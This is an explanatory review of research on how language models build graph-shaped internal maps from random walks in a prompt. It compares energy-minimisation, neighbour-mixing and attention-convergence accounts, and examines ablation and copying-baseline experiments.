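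Park and colleagues conclude that the model learns the structure of the graph before it can make valid predictions, and that the reorganised representations let it perform the task. They suggest that the model is implicitly searching for a low-energy arrangement.

The map appears before the correct predictions, which fits this account but is weak evidence for it, because one process could produce both. A small but consistent shift in the hidden states can change an average, whereas a valid word must score higher than every competing word before it receives most of the probability. A post in ICLR Blogposts argues for such an explanation, in which the map is a by-product of the attention heads that copy earlier word pairs.

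Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, found that geometry and prediction also change together on another measure. They gave the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model walks on a 6-by-6 grid of words, then tested it on new five-word walks. No four-word stretch of a test walk had appeared earlier in the prompt, although the individual steps could have. The model gave neighbours and other words similar scores near the start of a 1,024-token context, but scored neighbours clearly higher near the end.

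Their geometric measure follows the hidden states from one token to the next and records how sharply the path turns:

vₖ = xₖ₊₁ − xₖ, and cₖ = the angle between vₖ and vₖ₊₁

Here xₖ is the hidden state at token k, and an angle of zero means the path continues straight. In the middle layers, the paths became straighter as the context grew. Across five context lengths, the average straightness had a correlation of 0.99 with the scores of valid neighbours. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because any two quantities that rise steadily over five measurements will correlate strongly. Straighter paths also don't show that the representations form a grid, so the experiment supports a general link between context, geometry and prediction, but not the grid-shaped map in particular.

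### Days of the week in a new order

Words such as "apple" and "math" have no strong relationship for the prompt to contradict, so Park and colleagues repeated the experiment with the days of the week, which language models already arrange in a well-known way. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) had found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days in a circle, in calendar order. By intervening on this circle in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they also found that the models use it to calculate with days, such as when working out which day comes a certain number of days after another.

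This circle is best understood as seven separate points. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, gradually moved the representation of a day around the circle in an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The model's behaviour changed little near each day's point and rapidly between adjacent days. Times of day do not fill the gaps between the points either. Mentioning a clock time shifted a day's representation by at most 6.3 degrees, while adjacent days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and moving along the circle had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted. The circle represents the order of the days, much as the grid represents which words are neighbours.

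Park and colleagues arranged the seven days of the week in a shuffled order around a ring, so Monday might be next to Thursday and Friday. The prompt consisted of random pairs of neighbours from this ring. If context replaced the pretrained arrangement, the new ring should have appeared in the first two principal components, as the grid had.

Instead, the ring of days of the week in their usual order stayed in the first two components at layer 21, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. The energy measured on the new graph fell in those two components. *Structured In-Context Task Representations*, a workshop version of the study, describes this as building a representation in dimensions that the existing one does not use.

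The model's predictions at first followed the normal order of the week. That tendency dropped quickly once the pairs contradicted it, then faded slowly as the model shifted towards predicting the new neighbours. With enough context, the model performed well on the new ring, although the old one still accounted for more of the variation between its representations of the days.

So the context adds to the pretrained arrangement in the hidden states, even where it largely replaces that arrangement in the output. Sixteen class means can vary along as many as 15 components, and the plot of the apple grid shows only the first two. The ordinary meanings of the words could persist in the other 13, so a clear grid does not show that the model has discarded them.

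### Comparison with people

Earlier studies gave people a version of graph tracing with pictures instead of words, and Park and colleagues describe the results as very similar to their own. In one study, *A map of abstract relational knowledge in the human hippocampal–entorhinal cortex* (Garvert, Dolan and Behrens, 2017), 23 people saw 12 objects in an order set by a random walk on a graph. They only had to press a button to indicate each object's orientation, and none noticed the structure, even after nearly 1,600 presentations.

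The next day, the researchers showed them seven of the objects in random order in a brain scanner. The method relies on a brain region responding less to an object when the previous object has a similar representation there. In the entorhinal cortex, a region involved in memory and navigation, the response grew with the number of links between the two objects. The researchers converted these responses into distances and plotted them in two dimensions, which recovered the graph. Distances in the plot correlated with those in the graph at 0.65.

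Tacikowski, Kalender and colleagues (2024), in *Human hippocampal and entorhinal neurons encode the temporal structure of experience*, recorded individual neurons in 17 epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. The experiment used six pictures arranged on a graph. Some neurons that initially responded most strongly to one picture came to respond more strongly to its neighbours on the graph and less strongly to that picture.

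One difference in geometry is that, in both human studies, brain activity fit a predictive map better than a map of plain distances. A predictive map places two items close together if a walk from one is likely to reach the other soon, which pulls well-connected items in the middle of a graph towards each other. In Park and colleagues' plots, the middle of the grid is spread out instead.

The weekday result has a closer parallel in *An abstract relational map emerges in the human medial prefrontal cortex* (Baram, Nili and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained 23 people for three days on two graphs that contained the same objects in different positions, with the background colour indicating which graph applied. Brain scans showed signs of both graphs in the medial temporal lobe, which includes the entorhinal cortex, and the irrelevant graph slightly influenced people's choices. The evidence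 that the two coexist is not strong, because the signal for the relevant graph was absent in the second scanning session when the researchers tested it separately.

The researchers also looked for the map at different times. Garvert and colleagues tested people a day after the walk, with the objects in random order, so the map had outlasted the walk. Park and colleagues took their class means from the walk itself, in which every word comes straight after one of its graph neighbours. Lepori and colleagues came closer to the human test by measuring the same words again later in the prompt, in examples that followed the walk. The representations reflected the graph less faithfully in those examples than during the walk.

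## Why the graph shape appears

Researchers have offered three main explanations for the grid that appears in a model's representations during a long walk. Park and colleagues suggest that the model searches for an arrangement with low Dirichlet energy, in which neighbouring words are close together. Arditi (2026), in an article for ICLR Blogposts, argues that the grid is a side effect of attention heads copying information from the preceding word. Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025), in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*, derive it from attention that averages over a word's neighbours layer after layer.

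These explanations overlap more than they first appear to. They also share a difficulty, because the shape becomes clear only late in the prompt.

### Smooth and rough patterns

All three explanations use the same mathematics. Suppose each word in a graph gets one number, and call the set of numbers a pattern. The pattern is smooth, with low Dirichlet energy, if neighbouring words have similar numbers, and rough, with high Dirichlet energy, if they do not.

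In a ring of eight words, numbered j = 0 to 7, the basic patterns are waves:

xⱼ = cos(2πkj/8) or sin(2πkj/8)

Here k is the number of complete waves around the ring. When k = 0, all the words have the same number and the energy is zero. The roughest pattern is k = 4, where the numbers alternate between positive and negative. If the squares of the numbers in each pattern add up to 1, and each edge counts twice, the energy is 1.17 for one wave and 8 for four.

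Any graph has a similar set of patterns, the eigenvectors of its Laplacian matrix L = D − A, where A records which words are neighbours and D records how many neighbours each word has. *A Graph Signal Processing Perspective on Numerical Sequence Representations* (2026) treats these eigenvectors as the graph's version of Fourier modes, ordered from low frequency (smooth) to high frequency (rough).

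The smoothest pattern of a connected graph is constant, so it contains no information about the layout. Using the next two smoothest patterns as horizontal and vertical coordinates gives a drawing of the graph called a spectral embedding. For the ring, these are the two patterns with k = 1, which place word j at (cos(2πj/8), sin(2πj/8)), so the words lie on a circle. For a square grid, one pattern rises from left to right and the other from top to bottom, so the words lie on a grid.

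### Energy minimisation

Park and colleagues formally hypothesise only that energy falls as the context grows. They also claim, more broadly, that the model runs an implicit optimisation process to find the right structure. They support this broader claim with a theorem that links low energy to the shapes in their PCA plots.

The theorem concerns a matrix H with one row for each word's representation. Any such matrix splits into patterns u₁, u₂ and so on, each of which varies along its own direction in the model's internal space. If σₖ is the strength of pattern uₖ, the energy splits in the same way:

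E(H) = σ₁²E(u₁) + σ₂²E(u₂) + …

The theorem excludes the trivial solution, in which every word has the same representation, by requiring the strengths to be at least ε₁ > ε₂ > … > 0. The lowest-energy arrangement then has each strength at its minimum, with the greatest strength on the smoothest pattern, the next greatest on the next smoothest, and so on. PCA removes the constant pattern when it subtracts the average, so the first two principal components are the two patterns of the spectral embedding.

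Park and colleagues compared the two in Llama-3.1-8B, where a cosine similarity of 1 would be a perfect match:

| Graph | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
| Square grid | 0.950 | 0.954 |
| Ring | 0.942 | 0.930 |
| Hexagonal lattice | 0.745 | 0.755 |

The match is close for the grid and the ring but weaker for the hexagonal lattice. Even a perfect match would not show that the model minimises energy. The theorem proves only that minimising energy while keeping the representations spread out produces the shape, and other processes could produce it too. The theorem also doesn't explain what in the model would keep the representations spread out.

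*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) describes one such process for graphs that a network stores in its weights during training, rather than graphs in a prompt. In a simple network of this kind, the learned vectors line up with the graph's smoothest patterns without explicit pressure to do so. The paper attributes this to a bias in gradient descent.

The shape can also become clearer without a measurable fall in energy. Kowalyshyn and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B walks on a ring of 16 words. When they plotted the representations, the ring was partly visible after 200 tokens and clear after 1,400, but the energy, normalised for the overall spread, went from 0.785 to 0.828. The second figure has an uncertainty of 0.076, so this is weak evidence of a rise, but it is not the fall that the hypothesis predicts. The plot and the energy can disagree because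 the energy includes differences in every dimension, whereas the plot shows only two.

### Neighbour mixing

Arditi's explanation starts with the previous-token heads of the induction circuit, which copy information from the preceding word. In a walk on a graph, the preceding word is always a neighbour of the current one. Over many occurrences of a word, each of its neighbours precedes it about equally often, so the word's class mean should contain the word itself plus an average of its neighbours.

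Arditi tested whether this could produce a grid by itself. The toy model assigns each of the 16 words a random vector eᵢ with 4,096 coordinates, then mixes in its neighbours once:

ẽᵢ = eᵢ + (average of eⱼ over the neighbours j of word i)

PCA of the original vectors gave a shapeless cloud. After one round of mixing, it gave a clear 4-by-4 grid.

The ring of eight shows why. The average of a wave's values on either side of word j is

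½ cos(2πk(j − 1)/8) + ½ cos(2πk(j + 1)/8) = cos(2πk/8) cos(2πkj/8)

Mixing therefore leaves the form of the wave unchanged and multiplies it by 1 + cos(2πk/8). Independent random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular and almost equal in length, so they contain every pattern in about equal strength. Mixing makes these strengths unequal. The variance of a pattern depends on the square of its multiplier:

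| Waves around the ring (k) | Number of patterns | Multiplier | Multiplier squared | Share of variance after centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | removed |
| 1 | 2 | 1.71 | 2.91 | 73% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 25% |
| 3 | 2 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 2% |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The two patterns with k = 1 become the first two principal components, and plotting them against each other gives a circle. Before mixing, any two of the seven remaining patterns would have accounted for only about 29% of the variance.

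The circle is only part of the arrangement, as the squared distances between words show. They are in units of the squared length of one original vector:

| Steps apart on the ring | Before mixing | After mixing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 |

Mixing brings neighbours closer and moves all other pairs further apart. The Dirichlet energy falls by half while the total spread increases, so the fall doesn't come from shrinkage. But words three steps apart end up as far from each other as words on opposite sides of the ring, whereas on a real circle they would be closer.

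The same calculation blurs the line between mixing and energy minimisation. Halving every mixed vector leaves the shape of the plot unchanged and gives

½ẽᵢ = eᵢ − ¼[(eᵢ − eᵢ₋₁) + (eᵢ − eᵢ₊₁)]

This is exactly one step of gradient descent on the Dirichlet energy. A head that copies from the preceding word could therefore lower the energy as an optimiser would, even if a low-energy arrangement served no purpose in the model. The stronger claim that the model searches for structure would need further evidence, for instance that the model restores the arrangement after a researcher disturbs it.

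Neighbour mixing can also explain a ring in Park and colleagues' ring prompts, which consist of random pairs of neighbours, but the ring is fainter. Only the second word of each pair always follows a neighbour. The first word follows an arbitrary word from the previous pair, and these arbitrary words average out to the same vector for every word on the ring. The multiplier therefore becomes 1 + ½ cos(2πk/8), and the circle's share of the variance drops from 73% to 54%.

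#### Where the copied information goes

The toy model adds the neighbour's vector unchanged, which Arditi acknowledges is a significant simplification. A real attention head first multiplies the vector by matrices that discard much of it and can change the direction of the rest.

The result could be completely different if the head writes the preceding word's identity along directions unrelated to those the model uses for the current word. Two words would then become more alike if they shared a neighbour, but not if they were neighbours. In the ring of eight, words two steps apart would be closest, with a squared distance of 2.5, while the squared distance would be 3 for both adjacent and opposite words. The strongest pattern would be the alternating one, and the plot would not show a circle.

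The induction circuit has to distinguish "apple came before" from "this word is apple", which gives some reason to expect separate directions for the two, but the circle needs only a small overlap between them. If the copied vector has the same length as the original, the k = 1 patterns come first once the cosine similarity between the two vectors exceeds about 0.15.

Arditi's plot of individual hidden states suggests some overlap. It shows the last 200 positions of a 1,400-token walk in the same plane as the class means. The states for each word cluster by the preceding word, and each cluster tends to lie between the class means of the two words. In a separate experiment, the grid disappeared when Arditi disabled the 32 strongest previous-token heads.

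Neighbour mixing also explains Ransome's finding that the same words occupy a different plane of the model's internal space when their positions on the grid change. In the toy model, each principal component's direction is a weighted sum of the original word vectors, and the weights depend on each word's position. Rearranging the words assigns the weights to different vectors, so the direction changes. Ransome had expected the plane to depend only on the choice of words, and adopted Arditi's explanation for this result.

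#### Two graphs in one prompt

Kowalyshyn and colleagues present evidence against a purely local explanation. They built prompts from 100-token segments, each taken from a walk on either a grid or a ring. Both graphs used the same 16 words. When the two graphs were equally likely, the class means showed both shapes, in perpendicular subspaces. They argue that a mechanism based on local transitions would produce a single blend of the two graphs.

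The perpendicular subspaces are weaker evidence than they seem, because PCA always produces perpendicular components. A blend could also contain both shapes. If the words have unrelated positions in the two graphs, the smoothest patterns of the ring have little in common with those of the grid, and averaging over both sets of neighbours would strengthen both sets of patterns. Mixing each random vector in the toy model with its neighbours from both graphs could test whether the patterns separate as cleanly as they do in the language model.

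### Convergence over context and layers

Arditi's toy model has a single round of mixing, while Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers. Yang, Tanaka and Hu analyse repeated mixing. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the hidden states of each word approach a single vector as the context grows, and that over successive layers these vectors approach an arrangement that reflects the graph.

The most important assumption concerns attention. In a real transformer, the hidden states determine where each head attends, and the attention in turn changes the hidden states, which makes the whole process very hard to analyse. Yang, Tanaka and Hu avoid the problem by taking the attention patterns as given. They assume that attention in each layer is a weighted combination of four kinds:

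| What a word attends to | Effect on its representation |
|---|---|
| Occurrences of the same word | keeps the word's own vector |
| Occurrences of its neighbours | adds an average of the neighbours' vectors |
| Occurrences of any word | adds the same average to every word |
| The first token of the prompt | adds the same vector to every word |

The last two don't affect the map, since PCA removes whatever all the words share. For the other kinds, attention must not concentrate too heavily on early tokens, and it must spread over the relevant words roughly in proportion to how often they occur. The processing between attention layers also must not strengthen rough patterns enough to undo the smoothing.

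The first main theorem covers a single layer. Suppose that the hidden state of word x at position k differs from some fixed vector zₓ by no more than a constant divided by √k. After attention to a set of words f(x), the states still converge, now to

z′ₓ = Σ πᵧzᵧ / Σ πᵧ, summed over the words y in f(x)

Here πᵧ is the share of a long walk that falls on word y. With probability at least 0.999, the error again shrinks roughly as 1/√k, apart from a factor that grows with the logarithm of the prompt's length. The theorem lets us ignore individual positions and follow one vector per word through the network.

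The second theorem follows these vectors from layer to layer. If ρ_A is the weight on the same word and ρ_B the weight on its neighbours, each layer multiplies a wave on the ring of eight by

ρ_A + ρ_B cos(2πk/8)

When the weights are equal, this has the same effect as the toy model's mixing, apart from the overall scale. The circle accounts for 73% of the variance after one layer, 89% after two and 96% after three. For graphs in general, by the theorem, the rough patterns become negligible relative to the smooth ones as the context length goes to infinity, followed by the number of layers.

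The basic version of the theory leaves out the residual stream, so each layer replaces the existing state instead of adding to it. Including the residual stream slows convergence, because each word keeps more of its own vector. If ρ_A and ρ_B are both ½, each layer multiplies the strength of the k = 2 patterns relative to the circle by 0.59 without the residual stream and by 0.81 with it. The theorem therefore describes the direction in which a real model should move, but a model with 32 layers may not converge fully.

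#### Distorted grids and remaining energy

The theory offers an explanation for two details of Park and colleagues' results. The first is the grid's wide middle, which they attributed to how often the walk visits each word. Yang, Tanaka and Hu argue that the deeper cause is how attention uses those frequencies. An edge between words x and y has an effective weight of πₓπᵧ, the product of the two words' visit frequencies, so the model is in effect using a reweighted graph. On a 4-by-4 grid, an edge between two middle words has about 2.7 times the weight of an edge at a corner. A plot of the reweighted graph's smooth patterns closely resembles the distorted grid from Llama-3.1-8B.

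Part of the distortion would occur even without the reweighting. When all edges have the same weight, the spectral embedding of a 4-by-4 grid puts the two middle rows 1.41 times as far apart as an outer row and the row next to it, so a wider gap in the middle alone does not confirm the reweighting.

The energy also never reaches zero, although a complete collapse would easily minimise it. In the convergence theory, the energy falls because rough patterns fade, and some remains because smooth patterns persist. When Yang, Tanaka and Hu measured the patterns separately in Llama-3.1-8B, the total normalised energy fell from layer to layer while the energy in the two smoothest patterns rose. This supports their explanation of changes across layers, but Park and colleagues' hypothesis is about changes as the context grows.

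The theory also implies that the words' ordinary meanings fade to the extent that they form rough patterns on the new graph. This did not fully happen with the days of the week. Park and colleagues linked days that are far apart in the calendar, which should have made the usual weekly ring one of the rougher patterns, but the ring still dominated the representations at layer 21. The pretrained arrangement may start out too strong for the available layers to suppress.

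#### How well the assumptions hold

To check their assumptions, Yang, Tanaka and Hu measured where the attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B attend. More than 72% of the attention went to the same word, its neighbours or the first token. Attention to the first token adds nothing to the map, so this total does not measure how much the heads average over neighbours.

The check also doesn't test whether attention spreads over the neighbours in proportion to their frequency. A previous-token head puts nearly all its attention on one neighbour, the word just before. Such a head would count towards the 72% but violate the assumption. Arditi's clusters suggest the same problem, because states that converged to a single vector for each word should not still divide by preceding word after more than 1,000 tokens. The class means can form a grid in either case, so the grid can't show whether the averaging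 happens inside the model or only when researchers compute the means.

#### A test with noise

The theory predicts that a model will filter out random errors in a prompt, because they mostly add rough patterns. Yang, Tanaka and Hu tested this with a walk that had a 1% chance at each step of jumping to a random word. They counted the invalid steps in a moving window of 500 tokens. The input's error rate stayed constant, but the model's predictions contained fewer and fewer errors, and with enough context they were all valid.

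The prediction was correct, but a much simpler mechanism would also have passed the test. A window of 500 tokens contains only about five random jumps, so any particular wrong word rarely follows a given word, while each true neighbour follows it often. A model that counted which words had followed the current one and chose among the most frequent would also make no errors. A better test would use incorrect transitions that recur often enough to compete with the true neighbours but still form a rough pattern.

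### Why the shape appears late

Park and colleagues date the change by the speed-up in the model's accuracy. They fit one straight line to the slow phase and another to the fast phase, with context length on a logarithmic scale, and call the place where the lines meet the transition point. For grids of m by m words, the transition point T grows as a power law, where C and a are constants:

T ≈ C mᵃ

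They also found a power law for hexagonal lattices. To explain the sudden change, they suggest an analogy with percolation. Bond percolation starts with unconnected nodes and adds edges at random. At first there are only small clusters, but beyond a critical number of edges, a single large cluster forms and grows quickly.

Energy minimisation links the graph to PCA plots. If the edges seen so far leave the words in separate clusters, a pattern that is constant within each cluster has zero energy, even if it differs between clusters. The smoothest patterns then show which cluster a word belongs to, but not the graph's layout. These patterns start to reflect the shape of the graph only when most of the words are connected.

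The researchers call the analogy loose. Their graphs are small, which blurs any sharp transition, and a proper test would need graphs that differ in size by a factor of at least 100. The power law does not favour percolation in particular, because the transition point would also follow a power law, growing as m², if each word simply had to appear a fixed number of times.

A more basic problem is that a walk never produces separate clusters. Each step starts where the last one ended, so the words visited so far are always connected. The analogy therefore fits the ring prompts, which use random pairs, much better than the grid prompts, yet accuracy accelerates in both. A grid walk also covers the whole graph quite early. After 200 tokens, a walk on the 4-by-4 grid has crossed each of the 24 edges an average of about eight times, but accuracy in Arditi's replication took roughly 1,000 tokens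 to reach 0.90.

Neighbour mixing has the opposite problem of predicting a grid too soon. Arditi points out that previous-token heads are active from the start of the prompt and lists the late appearance as unexplained. Better averaging over a longer walk can't fully explain the delay, because the class means cover only the last 50 tokens and stop improving once the walk is longer than that. Something inside the model must also change. Induction heads are a natural candidate because they have nothing to match until words recur, but the grid remained when Arditi disabled the 32 strongest.

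Context length matters in the convergence theory because the states of each word approach their common vector as the prompt grows. But the error shrinks gradually, as 1/√k, so halving it takes about four times as much context, and there is no length at which the map should suddenly appear. Under the theory, the change could be sharper if attention to neighbours grew stronger during the prompt. The theory takes attention as given, so it cannot predict whether this happens, but researchers could measure it directly.

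The timing also varies between models in ways that none of the explanations predicts. In experiments by Lepori and colleagues, OLMo 2 formed a 16-word line and then lost it. If the model was minimising energy, the energy should not have risen again, and under the convergence theory more context should only have sharpened the line. The previous-token heads still had a neighbour to copy from in every pair, so the copying explanation does not predict the loss either.

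## Whether the graph shape drives the model's predictions

After reading a long walk on a grid, a model predicts valid next words and its class means form a grid. Park and colleagues believe that this grid of class means makes the predictions possible. In their account, the model predicts "bird" or "house" after "apple" because it now represents those words as neighbours of "apple". Arditi argues in an ICLR Blogposts article that the induction circuit instead copies words that followed "apple" earlier in the walk, and that the grid of class means is a by-product of neighbour mixing in the circuit's first stage.

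Under both accounts, the grid and the good predictions should appear in the same prompts, so researchers have to remove either the grid or the copying heads to tell the accounts apart. A model that relies on the grid should still predict well without its copying heads, while one that relies on copying should still predict well without the grid, provided that removing the grid leaves the copying circuit intact. It is hard to remove one without affecting the other, because both may depend on the same previous-token heads.

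### Copying baselines

Park and colleagues considered copying themselves and compared Llama-3.1-8B with an ideal copier. The copier scores 1 if the current word has already appeared in the prompt, because it can repeat whatever came next, and 0 otherwise. If each of the l words in a prompt is a random draw from n possible words, the copier's expected score is

p₁ = 1 − ((n − 1)/n)ˡ

A stricter copier needs to have seen the word twice:

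p₂ = p₁ − (l/n)((n − 1)/n)ˡ⁻¹

For a grid of 25 words, the formulas give these scores:

| Words in the prompt | One sighting needed | Two sightings needed |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| 50 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Llama's accuracy didn't follow either curve on this grid or on a ring of 50 words. On hexagonal lattices of 48 to 286 words, it was generally lower than both curves. Park and colleagues take this as a sign that the model uses some other process.

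The comparison shows that the model is not an ideal copier. But it would be evidence against copying in general only if the model did better than the ideal copier, because a model that does worse may be copying imperfectly.

The formulas also treat the words as independent draws, but a walk often returns to a word it has just left. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) instead counts sightings in actual walks. It describes the resulting curves as showing when copying becomes possible, not as upper limits on what a model could achieve.

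A much simpler rule, always predicting the word just before the current one, would beat both curves. Every step on the grid is reversible, so that word is always a valid next word, and a model following the rule would score 1 from the second word onwards with no memory of the rest of the walk. High accuracy on this task is therefore not in itself evidence of a map, although Llama's low accuracy early in the prompt shows that it does not follow this rule consistently.

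### Copying that improves gradually

The one-sighting curve assumes that a single example makes the copier certain. Induction heads can be more cautious, as D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, found in small two-layer transformers. When the circuit matches only the current token, their formula for the probability of a next token m becomes

P(m) = (c/V + wN(m) + R(m)) / (c + wN + R)

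Here N is the number of earlier places that followed the current token, and N(m) is the number of those that held m. R and R(m) are the same counts for all other places, and V is the size of the vocabulary. w sets how much more a match counts than a non-match. If w is very large and c is zero, the circuit counts only exact matches. If w is smaller, its output also depends on how common each token is overall.

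The constant c comes from attention to a special token at the start of the sequence. It acts like imaginary observations spread evenly over the vocabulary, which keep the model's predictions from becoming certain after one or two real observations.

D'Angelo and colleagues trained their models on sequences of five different tokens, in which each token's probabilities depended on the two before it. Exact counting did badly on short sequences because many pairs had occurred rarely or never. The trained models did better, and came close to the best possible predictor where the researchers could calculate it. In line with the theory, models without a start token spread some attention over partial matches, while models with one could give it a fixed share of attention. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) reviews other studies in which small models learned to count and smooth continuations.

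Smoothing changes what copying predicts for graph tracing. Suppose that a copier ignores non-matches and has the equivalent of seven imaginary observations, almost none of which fall on valid words because the vocabulary is so large. After N earlier occurrences of the current word, its accuracy is N/(N + 7). On a 16-word grid, N is about l/16:

| Words in the prompt | Ideal copier, one sighting | Smoothed copier |
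|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.96 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| 400 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

The last row matches Llama's accuracy only because the number seven was a free choice, so the shape of the curve is more informative. N/(N + 7) rises slowly and then more steeply when plotted against the logarithm of the context length, much as Llama's accuracy does. A copier with no map can therefore fall short of both baselines and still show two phases. D'Angelo and colleagues did not test large language models, so it is still unknown whether Llama's induction heads smooth their estimates in this way.

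### Moving a word across the map

Park and colleagues also ran a small causal experiment. They changed the hidden state of the last word in a walk only along the first two or three principal components, setting those coordinates to another word's average. If the map drives the predictions, giving the hidden state for "apple" the coordinates of "sun" should make the model predict the neighbours of "sun".

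They tried every other word as the target in each of 1,000 prompts. The table shows how often the model's top prediction was a neighbour of the target:

| Intervention | Ring | Grid | Hexagonal lattice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two components changed | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| Three components changed | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| No change | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Random vector | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.06 |

The scores with no change are above zero partly because words that are close together on a graph can share neighbours.

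These components clearly affect the model's predictions, although Park and colleagues stress that they do not fully explain them. But the components carry more than a word's position in the graph. In Arditi's toy model, each component's direction is a weighted sum of the original word vectors, so moving a state from "apple" towards "sun" would remove some of the "apple" vector and add some of the "sun" vector. An induction head in a later layer could then attend to earlier occurrences of "sun" and copy what followed them. In a late layer, the change might also transfer part of the prediction for "sun" directly.

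Two coordinates are enough to place a word on a ring, yet adding a third component to the intervention raised the success rate from 0.61 to 0.77. This gives some reason to suspect that the intervention changes more than position, since the third component may have made the state more like that of the target word in other respects.

### Disabling the copying heads

Arditi tested the circuit in Llama-3.1-8B. He first ranked all 1,024 heads by how strongly they behaved as induction heads, and again by how strongly they behaved as previous-token heads, using repeated random sequences as Olsson and colleagues had done. He then set the outputs of the highest-ranked heads to zero while the model read 1,400-token walks on the 16-word grid.

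| Heads disabled | Approximate accuracy | Grid in the class means |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | Clear |
| 4 strongest induction heads | 0.60 | Not reported |
| 32 strongest induction heads | 0.40 | Intact |
| 2 strongest previous-token heads | Below 0.60 | Not reported |
| 32 strongest previous-token heads | 0.30 | Disrupted |
| 32 random other heads | 0.85 | Not reported |

The result for the 32 induction heads is the most informative, because the model lost most of its accuracy while the grid remained visible. A visible grid is therefore not enough for good predictions. This rules out the simplest version of Park and colleagues' account, in which the rest of the model gets the neighbours directly from the grid. The result is still compatible with a version in which the induction heads themselves use the grid, for example to select which earlier positions to attend to.

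Disabling the previous-token heads is less useful for choosing between the accounts. It disrupted the grid, but it also cut off the information that induction heads need to find a match, and it may have hidden the preceding word, which is itself a valid answer. Any of these could explain the loss of accuracy. To show that the grid is only a by-product, Arditi would have to remove it while copying still works, and none of these ablations does that.

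With its 32 strongest induction heads disabled, the model still reached an accuracy of 0.40, about twice what it would get by guessing among the 16 words, and its accuracy continued to rise as the walk grew longer. With the previous-token heads disabled, accuracy levelled off instead. Weaker induction heads or the map could account for the remaining improvement. According to the conference abstract for the ICLR Blogposts article, induction circuits can "fully" explain performance on the task, but these ablations don't establish that. The article itself describes its explanation as incomplete.

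The random heads are a reasonable control for the number of heads removed, but not for how much those heads normally contribute. Setting a head's output to zero disturbs later layers more when that output is normally large. Replacing each head's output with its average would have been a less disruptive test.

### Removing the map

Ransome tried the complementary experiment, which removes the map and leaves the heads in place. The plane containing the map varies slightly between walks, even when the layout stays the same, so Ransome took the first two principal components from each of ten walks and applied PCA to these 20 directions. Three directions captured 93.3% of the variation among them.

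Ransome deleted this three-dimensional subspace from the model's hidden states in ten 1,500-token prompts with the same layout. Average accuracy fell from 89.4% to 69.5%. When Ransome deleted a random three-dimensional subspace instead, accuracy was 89.7%.

Disabling the 32 strongest previous-token heads reduced accuracy to 28%, and deleting the subspace as well reduced it to 20%, close to the 18.8% expected from guessing among the 16 words. Ransome concludes that the map is a significant part of how previous-token heads help the model predict, though not the only part.

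#### Is a random subspace a fair control?

Deleting a random three-dimensional subspace is harmless, but such a subspace contains on average only 0.07% of a vector's squared length, because Llama's hidden states have 4,096 dimensions. Ransome chose the map's directions because the words differ a great deal along them. Deleting those directions might damage the model's record of which word it has just read, whether or not the arrangement of the words matters.

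In Arditi's toy model, the map's directions are combinations of 16 almost perpendicular word vectors. Deleting three of these directions therefore removes on average about 19% (3/16) of the squared length of each original word vector, roughly 250 times as much as deleting three random directions. The word an induction head searches for would then be less distinct, so the copying account also predicts a loss of accuracy.

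The combined experiment strengthens this concern. In Arditi's plots, disabling the 32 strongest previous-token heads had already disrupted the grid, but then deleting the subspace removed about 8 of the 9 percentage points by which the model still exceeded chance. Unless a faint grid had survived, the deleted directions must have contained something else that the model used.

A better control would delete three directions along which the same words differ equally strongly but do not form the grid. Ransome already had candidates, having found that the map lies in an almost unrelated plane when the same words are placed differently on the grid. Deleting a plane from one of those other layouts, matched for how much the words vary along it, would damage the information that distinguishes the words but leave more of the current map intact. If accuracy fell just as far, the grid arrangement would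 explain little of the drop.

### Two graphs that compete

Kowalyshyn and colleagues argue that the model copies and uses a representation of the whole graph at the same time. They mixed segments of grid and ring walks in their prompts and varied the share of each graph.

Part of their evidence is behavioural. They fitted the accuracy curves with a version of the belief-updating model from *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, adding a penalty for complex graphs. The language model needed more context to learn the grid than the ring, and the fitted penalty was positive. They take this as a sign that the language model is inferring structure, because induction heads should collect transitions in the same way on any graph.

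However, their measure of complexity is the number of edges multiplied by four bits. The grid has 24 edges and the ring has 16, so the grid scores 96 bits and the ring 64. If a copier needed to see each transition a certain number of times, it would also need about 1.5 times as much context for the grid. With only two graphs, the experiment can't separate these explanations. A larger share of ring segments also delayed learning of the grid, but a copier would show the same delay because it would see fewer grid transitions in a prompt of the same length.

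#### Both shapes at once

When half of the segments came from each graph, the class means showed both shapes, but neighbour mixing could produce this too. Suppose each word's vector mixes equally with its neighbours from the two graphs. Mixing with ring neighbours alone multiplies the smoothest patterns of a 16-word ring by 1.92. Giving those neighbours half the weight lowers the multiplier to about 1.46, provided the words' places on the grid are unrelated to their places on the ring. The grid's smoothest patterns are amplified similarly, while patterns unrelated to either graph have a multiplier near 1. Both shapes would stand out, although they might not separate as neatly as in the published plots.

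Each segment comes from only one graph, but a class mean can combine occurrences from several segments. The means could therefore contain both the grid and the ring even if the model represented only the grid during grid segments and only the ring during ring segments. Computing separate class means for the two kinds of segment would show whether the model represents both shapes at once.

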